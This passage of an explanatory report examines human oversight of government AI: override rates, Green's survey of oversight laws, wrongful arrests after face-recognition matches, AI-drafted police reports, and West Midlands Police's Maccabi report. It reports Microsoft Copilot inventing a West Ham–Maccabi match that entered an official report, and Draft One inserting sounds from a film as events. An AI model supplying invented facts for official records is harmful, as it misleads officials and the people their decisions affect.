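Very different values of e, c and f can give the same rate. Each clerk in this invented table handles 10,000 cases and agrees with the software in 99 percent of them.

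| | Wrong recommendations | Overrides | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful clerk, good tool | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Inattentive clerk, poor tool | 2,000 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 1,900 |
| Clerk overriding at random, good tool | 100 | 100 | 1 | 99 | 198 |

An override quota would not help. If the agency required clerks to disagree in 5 percent of cases, the careful clerk would have to reject 400 correct recommendations.

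The EU guidelines address someone who routinely applies automated profiles without any actual influence on the result. Green reads both the EU and British guidance as requiring officials to disagree with the software routinely, which is too strong a reading of the EU guidelines. A high agreement rate is a reason for a regulator to look further.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that an override button exists. An experiment could use planted errors, as reliance drills do, but estimating one person's catch rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 of them, so most agencies could test a team but not each member. A cheaper check is to give some officials the same files as their colleagues, but without the score.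 If the two groups' answers differ substantially, the score is influencing decisions, though the difference alone doesn't show whether it makes them better or worse.

### Green's survey of 41 policies

Green collected 41 documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. Of these, 23 were laws or bills, 8 were official guidance and 10 concerned risk assessment tools in American criminal justice and child welfare. He sorted them by the kind of oversight they call for.

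- Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, as the GDPR does.
- Fourteen emphasize that officials keep their discretion. All ten documents on the American tools are in this group.
- Seven require human input to be "meaningful".

The seven policies broadly agree that an official must understand how the algorithm works, be able to disagree with it, and be able to weigh all relevant information without depending on it. Green found no precise definition in any of them. Washington State's face recognition law comes closest, defining meaningful human review as review by trained people with authority to alter the decision. This definition covers authority and part of competence, but does not specify how much time the reviewer must have or what they must look at.

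His first objection is that people cannot do what these policies require. A ban on solely automated decisions encourages agencies to add a nominal reviewer, and a right to human intervention afterwards puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed. Where officials have discretion, he argues, experiments show that they defer to wrong advice and override good advice. He finds little evidence that explanations or training solve this.

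The objection is persuasive against any law that assumes oversight will succeed. As a general claim about officials, it is hard to reconcile with the results from Allegheny County, which Green acknowledged, and from Dane County, which came out after his survey. Since results differ so much between agencies, a legislature cannot know in advance whether the reviewers it requires will help.

The second objection is that human oversight makes faulty tools seem acceptable. Officials and vendors can praise a tool as more objective than people, then answer criticism by saying that people check it. According to Green, Austria's employment service praised its algorithm's precision while calling it a "second opinion" that staff would review. If the tool fails, people tend to blame the front-line worker rather than those who chose the tool.

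Green's main example is the Loomis ruling. The Wisconsin court allowed COMPAS scores to inform sentences but not to determine them, and it upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction here, because scores can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences. This criticism is partly unfair, since finding that a score made no difference in one case doesn't imply that scores should never make a difference. But the rule is still hard to apply, because in a close case a score that merely "informs" the judge can be the reason the defendant gets a longer sentence.

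### Whether a weak check beats none

If an agency will use a tool anyway, a reviewer who catches only a few errors is better than none whenever her overrides remove more harm than they add. Suppose the tool makes 120 errors in 1,000 cases and a weak review reduces them to 100. Abolishing the review would hurt 20 people. Green's proposal avoids this objection because he would keep human judgment, while making agencies justify a tool publicly before adopting it.

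His second objection concerns a different comparison, because the promise of review may be the reason the agency got the tool at all. Suppose officials working without it would make 80 errors. If the promise persuaded the legislature to approve the tool, the result is 20 extra errors, even though the review works as described. Let p be the chance that the legislature would have refused the tool without a promise of review. Let T be the errors of the tool alone, R those of the tool with review, and H those of officials without the tool. If H is lower than R, promising review reduces errors on average only if

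p < (T − R) / (T − H)

With these numbers the limit is 20/40, or one half. If officials alone would make 150 errors, the objection fails on this measure, because the tool with weak review is better than what it replaced.

Green's documents show that agencies and courts cite human review when they defend a tool. This doesn't prove that they would have dropped the tool without review, and nobody has measured how likely that is. The evidence that review enables a tool's use is stronger where the law requires review, as Washington State does for consequential decisions based on face recognition. There, a weak review gives an agency legal permission it would not otherwise have, so the state has good reason to demand evidence that the review works.

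Counting errors also ignores objections to a tool's purpose. A reviewer who catches every false match will not reassure someone who thinks the police should not scan crowds at all. As Green points out, better review makes such a tool harder to oppose, because its defenders can then cite its accuracy.

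## When an AI match can justify an arrest

Under the US Constitution's Fourth Amendment, police need probable cause, a sufficient factual basis, for an arrest or a search warrant. American law generally doesn't also require an official to have meaningfully reviewed an AI output before an arrest. A detective can lack probable cause even after studying a face match for an hour, and other evidence can provide it even if the detective hardly looked at the match.

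### Leads, corroboration and probable cause

An investigative lead is information that police can use to decide where to look next, but that does not by itself justify coercion, such as an arrest. Corroboration is evidence that supports the AI's conclusion but does not depend on its output. Suppose a face search matches a man to an image of a burglar. His fingerprint on the broken window would corroborate the match, but a detective's opinion that he looks like the burglar would not, because she is judging the same resemblance that produced the match.

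Courts treat anonymous tips in much the same way. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), a caller told police that a young man in a plaid shirt at a certain bus stop had a gun. Officers found him there, searched him and found a gun, but the Supreme Court held that the call had not justified the search. The description was accurate, but it did not show that the caller knew about a crime. Comparing two photographs has the same weakness, because the only evidence it provides that a suspect committed the crime is his appearance.

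Probable cause has no fixed percentage. The Supreme Court called it a "fair probability" in *Illinois v. Gates* (1983). In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), it upheld the arrest of one of three men in a car that contained cocaine, which suggests that the chance of guilt can be below 50 percent. On probability alone, some face matches might be enough. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the burglar's photograph is in the database, and the software ranks him first 90 percent of the time if it is. The top candidate will be the burglar in 54 percent of such searches. With a blurred image and a less complete database, those chances might fall to 50 percent for ranking him first and 40 percent for his photograph being there, and the top candidate would be the burglar only 20 percent of the time.

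The detective can't tell from the similarity score which of these searches she has run, so most police policies treat a match as only a lead. The restriction is a small burden when a phone call to the suspect's employer might settle the matter. It also suits the software, because a name that is right one time in five is a very useful lead even though it is a poor reason to arrest someone.

Police don't always follow these policies. Douglas MacMillan, David Ovalle and Aaron Schaffer of The Washington Post examined records from 23 police departments for *Arrested by AI* (2025). They found that 15 had arrested people after AI matches without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime, mostly against the departments' own rules.

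### Osorio v. Kilmer

A federal judge in eastern Kentucky considered such an arrest in November 2026. The detective had asked him to decide the case before either side gathered evidence, so the judge had to assume that the plaintiff's facts, given below, were true. Diario Judicial, an Argentine legal news site, describes the opinion in detail.

On 30 August 2024, a man calling himself Ernesto Ramirez tried to cash a check at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. The teller thought his Texas driver's license was fake and turned him away, but the bank's cameras recorded his face clearly. A few weeks later, a Florence detective, Ryan Kilmer, ran a still from the video through face recognition software. It linked the man to a police mugshot and to a Facebook profile under a different name. Kilmer concluded, for reasons not explained in the record, that the profile belonged to the man in the mugshot,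 Alain Vizcay Osorio. Osorio and the man at the bank were both Black men with facial hair, but in the images filed with the court, they had different features, haircuts, complexions and head shapes.

Kilmer then signed a criminal complaint, the sworn statement a judge relies on to decide whether to issue an arrest warrant. Without mentioning AI, he swore that he had found the mugshot using investigative tools, that he had compared it with the video, and that the men matched.

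Police arrested Osorio in Florida on 9 January 2025. He lived in Nebraska, but they took him to Kentucky, where he stayed in custody until he made bail on 24 January. A grand jury indicted him in March. In May, prosecutors dropped the charges for good because he had shown he was at work in Nebraska when the man presented the check.

Osorio sued Kilmer for unlawful arrest and malicious prosecution. A warrant that looks valid normally defeats a claim of unlawful arrest, but a rule that goes back to *Franks v. Delaware* (1978) makes an exception if the officer knowingly or recklessly included false or misleading information in his statement and the rest of it would not have established probable cause. Judge S. Chad Meredith found that only the complaint's words about investigative tools and matching photographs connected Osorio to the bank, since everything else in it described the crime.

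Kilmer relied on an earlier appeals court ruling, *Snyder v. United States*, that failing to verify information does not make an arrest unlawful. Meredith answered that the information in *Snyder* came from an FBI file, and that nobody in that case accused the officer of misleading the judge. He saw a material difference between not checking the FBI's work and doing nothing to corroborate an AI's. He ruled that the Fourth Amendment does not let a detective leave the assessment of probable cause to AI, and that it forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (quoted in ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026).

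The police department's own policy counted against the detective because it said that a face match could not establish probable cause without further investigation. Meredith therefore treated Kilmer as having been on notice. This gives such policies more force than their drafters may expect. A model policy from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025) states that a proven violation can lead only to internal discipline or criminal charges. Even if a breach is not itself grounds for a lawsuit, a judge can use the policy as evidence of what the detective knew.

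Kilmer also claimed qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages personally unless they violated a clearly established right. He pointed out that Osorio had cited no case holding that police may not rely on face recognition alone. Meredith refused him immunity because earlier rulings had barred officers from basing probable cause on unreliable evidence and from obtaining arrests with recklessly false statements. He also thought the violation was so obvious that any reasonable officer would have recognized it even without those rulings.

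To illustrate the second ground, Meredith imagined a detective investigating a bank robbery who walks down the street with a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers to questions. The detective asks it about each passer-by. It answers no for the first and yes for the second, so he requests a warrant for the second and swears that he used investigative tools. Meredith accepted that face recognition is probably more reliable than the toy, but he saw little difference in principle between trusting it without question and trusting the toy.

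The comparison is unfair to the technology, because the toy's answer has nothing to do with the passer-by, while a search that picks a few faces out of millions usually narrows the list of possible suspects a great deal. It works much better as a criticism of the sworn statement. A judge who reads only that a detective used investigative tools can't tell whether he means a fingerprint laboratory or a toy, so she can't assess how much to trust his conclusion. NACDL's *Ohio v. Tolbert* (2026), a brief supporting the defense in a murder case, accuses an Ohio detective of a similar omission.

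Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and Meredith noted that he could still get immunity if the evidence shows a fuller investigation. The judge gave him 14 days to answer the amended lawsuit and set a scheduling hearing for 19 November 2026. The ruling is a trial court's decision and does not bind other courts, but it is an unusually direct statement that a match alone is not enough to justify an arrest.

### Matches that change hands

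Osorio accuses one detective of running a search and then concealing it. When the match comes from another agency, the officer who asks for the warrant may know little about the search.

Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, spent nearly six months in jail for bank thefts in Fargo, North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. *Tennessee Grandmother's $10M Lawsuit Exposes the Risks of AI Policing* (Wendela) reports that she sued the city and one of its detectives for $10 million on 15 September 2026. She says an investigator in neighboring West Fargo ran a face search that returned her social media photograph as a lead. She alleges that West Fargo police judged the match uncorroborated, but that the Fargo detective, Lucas Heck, asked for a warrant anyway. No witness at the banks had identified her, and she says she did not look like the woman in the footage. Her lawyer obtained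 bank records that placed her in Tennessee, and prosecutors dropped the case on Christmas Eve 2025. Police have acknowledged a few errors, including relying on a partner agency's AI tools.

If Lipps is right, Heck, the Fargo detective, was in a worse position than Kilmer in one respect. Kilmer ran the search himself, while Heck asked for a warrant based on another department's lead after that department had decided the lead was not enough. No court has yet ruled on Lipps's allegations.

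A match can also reach police from someone they have never met. In 2021, banks in Maryland sent a picture of a woman suspected of fraud to a mailing list for police and private investigators. Somebody on the list ran it through face recognition and replied with the name of Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma. According to Davis Vanguard's *Woman Wrongly Jailed for Six Months Over Facial Recognition Error Seeks Apology* (2026), the detective's warrant application said he had confirmed the identification by comparing photographs. Even passport officers did badly at this task in White's experiment, so his comparison was weak confirmation.

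Even a correct match can lead to the wrong arrest, because a match identifies the culprit only if it names the person in the picture and that person committed the crime. In Lipps's case, the photograph was connected to a fake ID that the thief used, and was not confirmed to show the thief. The Florida Trib's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026) describes a Jacksonville case in which the match was correct but the man in the pictures was innocent. Someone sent photographs of a man identified only as Nick to an undercover officer posing as a 13-year-old girl. Face recognition correctly found Nick, a supermarket assistant manager, but the sender was an impostor who had taken the pictures from the internet. A better algorithm would not have helped Nick, because investigators had to find out who was using the account.

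A judge signed the warrant for Nick, and prosecutors pursued the charges. Similarly, a grand jury indicted Osorio. Extra reviewers add little protection when each one relies on the first detective's conclusion.

### Robert Dillon and the 93 percent match

The police appeared to have more evidence against Robert Dillon. Shortly before midnight on 2 November 2023, a man allegedly tried to lure a young girl out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran an image of the man through FACES, a facial recognition system that the Pinellas County sheriff has operated since 2001. At its peak in 2021, more than 260 agencies could use it to search tens of millions of mugshots and driver's license photographs, according to Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition*. By Dillon's account, the image was a photograph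 of a screen showing the grainy footage, so it had lost detail twice before the search.

The software reported a 93 percent match with Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers. A restaurant employee then picked his picture from a photo lineup, and the police got a warrant based on the match and the employee's choice. They arrested him in August 2024, and he spent a night in jail. Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

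Dillon sued in June 2026 with help from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). In the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), he alleges that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach, that police relied on the algorithm instead of investigating, and that the lead investigator left evidence in his favor out of the warrant application. WUWF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful* (2026) describes some of that evidence. A restaurant employee had called the suspect a regular customer, and a search of license plate readers found no sign of Dillon's car nearby. When an officer phoned Dillon before the arrest, he denied any involvement and said he had a scar from his hairline to his nose.

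These facts aren't equally strong. Plate readers cover only some roads, so a lack of hits proves little, and grainy footage might not show a scar. The remark about a regular customer is stronger evidence, because few people regularly eat at a McDonald's five hours from home. If the allegation is true, the judge who signed the warrant should have known about it.

The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office declined to comment on the lawsuit. Sheriff T.K. Waters had earlier told a local television station that he would expect much more than a face recognition hit before an arrest, according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026). Investigators had evidence against Dillon beyond the face recognition hit, but much of it came from the lineup.

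### Why the witness's choice added little

A lineup is supposed to test a suspicion. If police suspect a man because his car was near the crime, and a witness who has never seen the car picks him out of six photographs, she has given them a new reason to suspect him. If software suggested him because he looks like the culprit, her choice is much weaker evidence, since she could easily pick an innocent lookalike by mistake.

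Bayes' rule shows how much weaker. In terms of odds, it is

odds after the pick = odds before × P(pick | culprit) / P(pick | innocent)

Suppose witnesses pick the true culprit from a lineup 70 percent of the time. If they pick an ordinary innocent suspect 10 percent of the time, a pick multiplies the odds of guilt by 7. If they pick an innocent lookalike chosen by software 50 percent of the time, a pick multiplies the odds by only 1.4. For a match with a 20 percent chance of being right, or odds of 1 to 4, multiplying by 7 would raise the chance of guilt to about 64 percent, but multiplying by 1.4 raises it to only about 26 percent.

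These rates are invented, and the second depends on how closely the innocent man resembles the culprit. If he were a perfect double, witnesses would pick him as often as the culprit, and a pick would be no evidence of his guilt. Better software can therefore make a witness's pick less reliable when the culprit is missing from the database, because it will find a closer lookalike.

The other people pictured in the lineup can make a mistaken identification more likely. Police usually choose these "fillers", people known to be innocent, because they look like the suspect. Dillon's lawyers point out that after a face search the fillers resemble the software's candidate, not the culprit. Each filler is then likely to look somewhat less like the culprit than the candidate does, so the candidate stands out to a witness who remembers the culprit well. A fairer lineup would use fillers who resemble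 the person in the footage as closely as the candidate does.

Showing the lineup to a second witness helps less than it seems to, because two people can easily make the same mistake about the same face. Jalil Richardson of Charlotte, North Carolina, spent 86 days in custody after software flagged him as an 85 percent match for a man who had sold a stolen car in Jacksonville. Investigators showed a lineup to the buyer and his brother, and Reason found no sign of any other investigation. Richardson's time cards showed that he was at work, and prosecutors dropped the charges. The sheriff's office replied that it was wrong to assume face recognition had been the deciding factor.

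Courts can accept a lineup identification as sufficient grounds for an arrest even when the suspect was in the lineup because of a face recognition match. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her for a carjacking in February 2023. Police had put her photograph in a lineup after a face recognition match, and the victim picked her. Federal judge Judith Levy called the arrest troubling but dismissed Woodruff's lawsuit in August 2025, according to White in *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police*. Levy held that Woodruff's lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause, and that the officer had not immediately known of evidence ruling Woodruff out as an accomplice. Her lawyer planned to appeal.

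The Woodruff and Osorio rulings are compatible, since Kilmer had no witness and allegedly misled the judge who issued the warrant. But together they leave police an easy way around the rule against relying on a match alone. A detective can show the software's candidate to a witness and present the witness's choice as corroboration, even though the software and the witness may be mistaken for the same reason.

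### How many wrongful arrests are known

By June 2026, the ACLU had identified at least 15 people whom American police had wrongly arrested since 2019 after relying on false face recognition matches. Its count in April was 14. The Florida Trib reported on Nick's arrest in September, but he may not belong on the list, because the software correctly identified the man in the photographs.

The true number is probably higher. A suspect who never learns that software suggested him can't complain about it, and sworn statements like Kilmer's make it hard to find out. The known cases also overrepresent people with good alibis. Osorio and Richardson had work records, and Lipps had bank records. An innocent man who was home alone has no similar evidence and may accept a plea bargain or lose at trial, and his case would then count as solved.

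The count also cannot be turned into an error rate, because nobody publishes how many arrests nationwide begin with a face search. Fifteen known wrongful arrests would be a small number out of many thousands of arrests, but judging the technology by that number would also require knowing how many wrongful arrests remain undiscovered.

### What police gain from face search

The best argument for face search is that detectives often have a picture of the culprit but no name. In 2018, police in Annapolis, Maryland, arrested a gunman who had killed five people at the Capital Gazette newspaper. He refused to identify himself, so they used the state's face recognition system to find out who he was. A false match would have done little harm, because they already had the right man in custody.

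James O'Neill, then New York City's police commissioner, gave figures for more routine use in *How Facial Recognition Makes You Safer* (2019). In 2018, his detectives asked for 7,024 searches and received possible matches in 1,851 cases, which led to 998 arrests, or about one for every seven searches. This shows that detectives found the tool useful, and some of those arrests surely solved crimes that would otherwise have remained open. But O'Neill did not report how many of the people arrested were guilty, or how many the detectives would have found without it.

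*Police Facial Recognition Applications and Violent Crime Control in U.S. Cities* (2024), by Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues, provides some evidence that the benefits are real. Across 268 American cities between 1997 and 2020, adopting face recognition was associated with lower rates of violent felonies and homicide. However, cities choose when to adopt it, and they may hire more detectives or install more cameras at the same time, which could also reduce crime. The study also doesn't measure whether the tool raises the clearance rate, the share of reported crimes that police solve. A department could test this by searching immediately in a random half of its less urgent cases, waiting a month in the rest, and comparing how many it had solved in each half by the end of that month.

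Police can also fairly point out that face search replaces showing witnesses books of mugshots, and that witnesses make many mistakes. According to the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, mistaken eyewitness identification played a part in about 69 percent of US convictions later overturned by DNA evidence. A detective who uses a match to decide whose alibi to check first may harm fewer innocent people than one who starts with a witness's guess. In the murder case against Tolbert, Ohio prosecutors argue that ordinary detective work had reinforced the match, according to Biometric Update's *Ohio case could redefine legal standards for police use of facial recognition*.

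Face search can also clear people. Andrew Conlyn was charged with vehicular homicide in Florida over a crash in which he said he had been the passenger. His lawyer used Clearview AI to identify a passer-by who had pulled him from the car, Kashmir Hill reported in The New York Times in 2022. The passer-by confirmed that Conlyn had been in the passenger seat, and prosecutors dropped the case. The match was useful only because it led to a witness with independent knowledge of the crash.

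### Detroit's rules and state laws

Detroit has some of the strictest rules on turning a match into an arrest, which it adopted after a wrongful arrest. In October 2018, a thief stole watches from a Shinola store in the city. The footage was poorly lit, and the thief wore a hat and never looked directly at the camera, according to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2024). Software still listed Robert Williams as a possible match. A security contractor who had watched the video but had not been in the store then picked him from a photo lineup. Police arrested Williams in January 2020 and held him for 30 hours.

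The city paid him $300,000 and settled his lawsuit in June 2024 with these terms.

- Police may not arrest anyone based solely on a face recognition result, or on a photo lineup that directly follows one.
- They may not hold a lineup based solely on a match. They first need independent and reliable evidence linking the person to the crime.
- Officers must receive training on the technology's risks, including its higher rate of errors for people of color.
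- The department must audit every case since 2017 in which it used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

The federal court can enforce the settlement for four years. The settlement's lineup rules matter most because they prohibit the procedure that led to Woodruff's arrest. Under these rules, Detroit police would have needed evidence against her besides the AI match before showing her photograph to the victim.

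State laws are usually looser. Washington and Colorado bar police from using face recognition results as the sole basis for probable cause, and under Maine's law such results do not establish probable cause without other evidence. Read literally, these laws would allow an arrest based on a match and a contaminated lineup. Maryland's 2024 law requires additional, independently obtained evidence, which is closer to corroboration as defined here. But David Rocah, an ACLU of Maryland lawyer, complains in Davis Vanguard's report that the state refused to specify what further investigation police must do. A detective could argue that a witness's lineup choice is independently obtained because a person made it.

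Virginia instead forbids police to include a face match in an affidavit for a search or arrest warrant, so they must establish probable cause with other evidence. A defendant may still use a match as evidence of innocence. But a judge who reads about a witness's choice may not learn that software selected the person in the lineup, so she may treat the choice as a factor of 7 when it is nearer 1.4. Detroit's rule avoids this problem by controlling when police may hold the lineup. New Jersey lawmakers are considering a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants, according to ID Tech.

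Detroit's approach will let some robbers go free. Suppose a stranger robs a woman in front of a good camera and leaves no fingerprints, so police have only a match and her memory of his face. If the match has a 54 percent chance of being right and she picks the same man, the chance rises to about 62 percent, even with the lower factor of 1.4. Many judges would call that probable cause, but Detroit's police could not arrest him without more evidence. How many robbers go free depends on how often detectives find other evidence when they have to look for it. A department could begin to estimate this by counting the matches in its files that it dropped for lack of corroboration.

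## When AI drafts the official record

Kilmer allegedly misled the judge who issued his warrant by not disclosing that software had picked Osorio. When software drafts the record, its role can disappear without anyone intending to hide it. A risk score is recognizable as software output, but a drafted report has the same form as one the official would have written herself. Once she signs it, prosecutors and judges take each sentence for something she saw, heard or looked up.

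Suppose a police report contains the sentence "The driver was unsteady on his feet." If the officer wrote it, she was recording an observation, and a lawyer can question her about it. But software may have added it as a guess because the conversation was about drinking, and she may have overlooked it. A later reader can't tell which happened, so he can't discount the sentence as he might discount a risk score. The officer also has to notice what a draft leaves out, without anything on the page to remind her.

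### From recording to signature

Axon's Draft One, which police in Fresno, California, use according to the radio station KVPR (2025), takes an officer through these steps.

1. Her body camera records the incident and uploads the sound, and software transcribes it.
2. A language model turns the transcript into a narrative. Police Magazine puts the wait at no more than five minutes after the incident ends.
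3. She reads the draft, fills in missing details and corrects the rest.
4. She puts the text into the department's records system and signs the report as her own.

In 2024, Sergeant Matt Gilmore of Oklahoma City and his police dog searched for a group of suspects for nearly an hour. He would normally have spent another 30 to 45 minutes writing the report, according to the Associated Press (2024), but the AI tool Draft One produced one in eight seconds. It included the color of the suspects' car, which another officer had mentioned but Gilmore did not remember hearing.

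A recording can therefore hold more than an officer remembers, but its audio leaves out a lot, such as a hand moving toward a pocket, the smell of alcohol, or the officer's reason for searching a car. Vendors mostly stick to audio because they think programs that interpret images don't work well enough, according to The Independent's *Judge's footnote on immigration agents using AI raises accuracy and privacy concerns*. An officer can describe aloud what she sees, but this is hard to do during a struggle.

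Microphones also pick up sounds that have nothing to do with the incident. In 2025, the television station Fox 13 reported that a draft in Heber City, Utah, described an officer turning into a frog after the microphone recorded the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background. Nobody would sign that by mistake, but a line about a gun from a crime drama would be easier to miss.

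Axon's Draft One does not keep the first version of a report it writes. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2025), a digital-rights group, quotes an Axon representative as saying that once the officer closes the browser tab, "it's gone". Axon did not want its customers to have extra copies to disclose. Another Axon employee argued that nobody expects an officer using a word processor to save every version of a report.

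Draft One is a poor match for a word processor, because an officer using a word processor writes every version herself. With Draft One, checking the AI's first draft against the signed report would show which sentences she wrote. The camera footage usually survives, so a defense lawyer can check many of the facts against it, but he can't tell from it whether the officer noticed those facts herself.

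### Whether drafting saves time

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025) notes that supporters of these tools point to the time they could save. A sergeant in Fort Collins, Colorado, told Police Magazine that his agency spent 82 percent less time on reports. KQED reports that the same department averaged 8 minutes with Draft One and 23 without, a 65 percent reduction. Officers in Campbell, California, estimated they saved about 50 hours in the first month. But if officers chose the tool for their simpler incidents, those reports would have taken less time anyway.

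*No Man's Hand* (2024) avoids this problem by reporting a randomized trial of 85 patrol officers and 755 reports at a medium-sized department. The researchers registered their analysis plan beforehand. AI assistance made no significant difference to how long reports took. The researchers also compared how report times changed over a full year for officers with and without the tool, and again found no saving across 6,084 reports.

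The department was in Manchester, New Hampshire. Techdirt explains that Ian Adams, a criminologist and former police officer, used time stamps showing when officers started and filed each report. Officers with the tool spent much of their time removing irrelevant material, correcting errors and adding important facts missing from the draft. A lieutenant who took part in the research concluded that officers found it easier to type the reports themselves.

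The trial covered one department and an early version of the product. Time stamps also include interruptions, which make a small saving hard to detect, but a saving as large as the one Fort Collins claimed should have been visible. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, reached a similar conclusion without an experiment, dropping Draft One after three months because reviewing the drafts used up too much of the time saved, according to EFF.

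A large time saving would not necessarily be an improvement. An officer who finishes the report of an hour-long search in eight minutes can't have replayed the recording, so she has checked the draft only against her memory. Officers who type their own reports also rely on memory, but they don't have to use it to catch errors in text they didn't write.

Agencies still have reasons to keep using the software. Many of the Manchester officers believed that it made them faster, despite what the time stamps showed, and a department may value a tool its officers like. Staff shortages also make the software appealing. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, told investors that software could automate at least half of a police department's workload and that understaffed departments were moving money from hiring to technology, according to Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?*. A sergeant in Pima County,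 Arizona, called the workload estimate absurd.

### How the drafts read

Even if the tools save no time, better reports could justify them. The ACLU of Oregon describes a study in which 92 police supervisors, with an average of 22 years' experience of approving reports, read reports from a set of 80, 20 of which began as Draft One drafts. The supervisors did no better than a coin flip at telling the two kinds apart. They also rated the reports for clarity, completeness, grammar, accuracy and usefulness. Adams, one of the researchers, says the AI-assisted reports did better on objective measures of the text, but only in a narrow sense.

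Axon ran its own double-blind study, in which 24 outside experts assessed 120 narratives, with two experts reading each one (Axon, 2024). Axon reports that the AI drafts scored significantly better than officers' own narratives on terminology and coherence. The company had an interest in this result, but it is plausible, since language models are good at producing orderly prose with the right terms.

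A reader who has only the report can judge whether it seems accurate but not whether it matches what happened. Polished prose may make errors harder to spot, though these studies did not test that. A better test would be to insert known errors into draft reports of staged incidents and count how many the officers corrected. The Manchester officers clearly caught some errors, but the trial's time stamps can't show how many they missed.

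The supervisors failed to recognize AI-assisted reports by reading them, so a sergeant who wants to check such reports more carefully needs them to be labeled.

### A football match that never took place

AI can also add false statements to an official record when an agency uses it for research. In November 2025, the English football club Aston Villa was due to play the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham. West Midlands Police initially planned to admit the visiting fans, but changed its position after talking to Dutch police and reading official reports about disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam a year earlier.

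On 16 October, Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group, a local body that advises on safety at events, decided that the visitors should get no tickets. After public criticism, its chair asked the police for a written report so the group could reconsider the decision on 24 October. In that report, the police wrote that Maccabi had last played in the United Kingdom on 9 November 2023, against the London club West Ham. There was no such match; West Ham played the Greek club Olympiacos that evening, as any list of results would have shown.

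The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told inspectors that the force had not used AI to prepare the report, and he repeated this to Parliament's Home Affairs Committee on 6 January 2026. He and an assistant chief constable blamed a faulty Google search. But another member of the force told the inspectors that the match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination", a falsehood generated by a language model.

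Guildford then wrote to the committee to apologize and name Copilot as the source, Sky Sports reported. He said he had believed the Google explanation until a few days earlier. This is possible, because nothing in the finished sentence showed its source. Shabana Mahmood, the home secretary, said she had no confidence in him, according to The Irish Times' *UK home secretary has ‘no confidence’ in police chief* (2026). He retired on 16 January.

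Andy Cooke, then head of the police inspectorate, reviewed about 200 documents and interviewed 20 people. His *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026) identified eight inaccuracies in the written report.

| Claim in the report of 24 October | What the inspectors found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in November 2023 | No such match; an interviewee blamed Copilot |
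| Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders gave 1,200; they had mentioned 5,000 for a match in Paris |
| More than 200 fans had links to the Israeli military | The force combined several sources and presented the result as fact |
| 500 to 600 fans targeted Muslim communities | Fans targeted individuals, not residential areas |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Official reports record three incidents involving flags |
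| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | One reported assault on one driver |
| They threw members of the public into a river | Someone threw a Maccabi fan into a canal |
| Several police officers suffered injuries | One officer lost some hearing |

In January, Cooke linked only the first of these to AI. The figure of 5,000 officers looks like a human mix-up, since the Dutch commanders had mentioned that number for a different match. But a month later, the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) cited confidential evidence that some of the key claims about Amsterdam had also come from a Copilot query. It did not identify the claims. The West Ham match is therefore the only specific error publicly traced to AI, though there may be others.

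The police first told the advisory group about the invented match in their written report, after the group had imposed the ban on 16 October. The match therefore can't have influenced the original decision, though it may have helped to sustain it. The claims about Amsterdam mattered more, and a commander had already included some of the inaccurate ones in a letter to the group's chair on 10 October. If those came from Copilot, AI had a part in the original decision, but the published evidence doesn't show when the force ran the query.

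Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had shaped the force's preference for a ban and how strongly it argued for one. He found no evidence that antisemitism played a part. The force had not passed all the material through its intelligence unit, and the commander responsible for intelligence did not help prepare the written report. An officer had also thrown away his handwritten notes of the video meeting with Dutch police, so inspectors could not establish what the Dutch had said.

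The Home Affairs Committee found that the force had failed to do even basic checks. Automation bias may have contributed, but the force also exaggerated claims that came from people, and its errors about the fans' behavior made the fans look more dangerous. Cooke's explanation fits this pattern better than a general trust in software does.

According to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026), the force has since barred AI from similar intelligence work. That ban would have kept out the West Ham match, but it would not have stopped staff from turning one reported assault into several, unless that claim also came from Copilot.

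The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) investigates serious complaints against police in England and Wales. In its latest update, on 26 August 2026, it said there were signs that Guildford, a staff member and a senior officer who led work on the report may have committed gross misconduct. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. Two other senior officers are under investigation for possible misconduct. The IOPC had made no findings against any of them and stressed that disciplinary proceedings might not follow.

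### When AI supplies the reasons

A false fixture is easy to disprove once somebody checks it, but an AI-written account of why an official acted is harder to check because only she knows her reasons.

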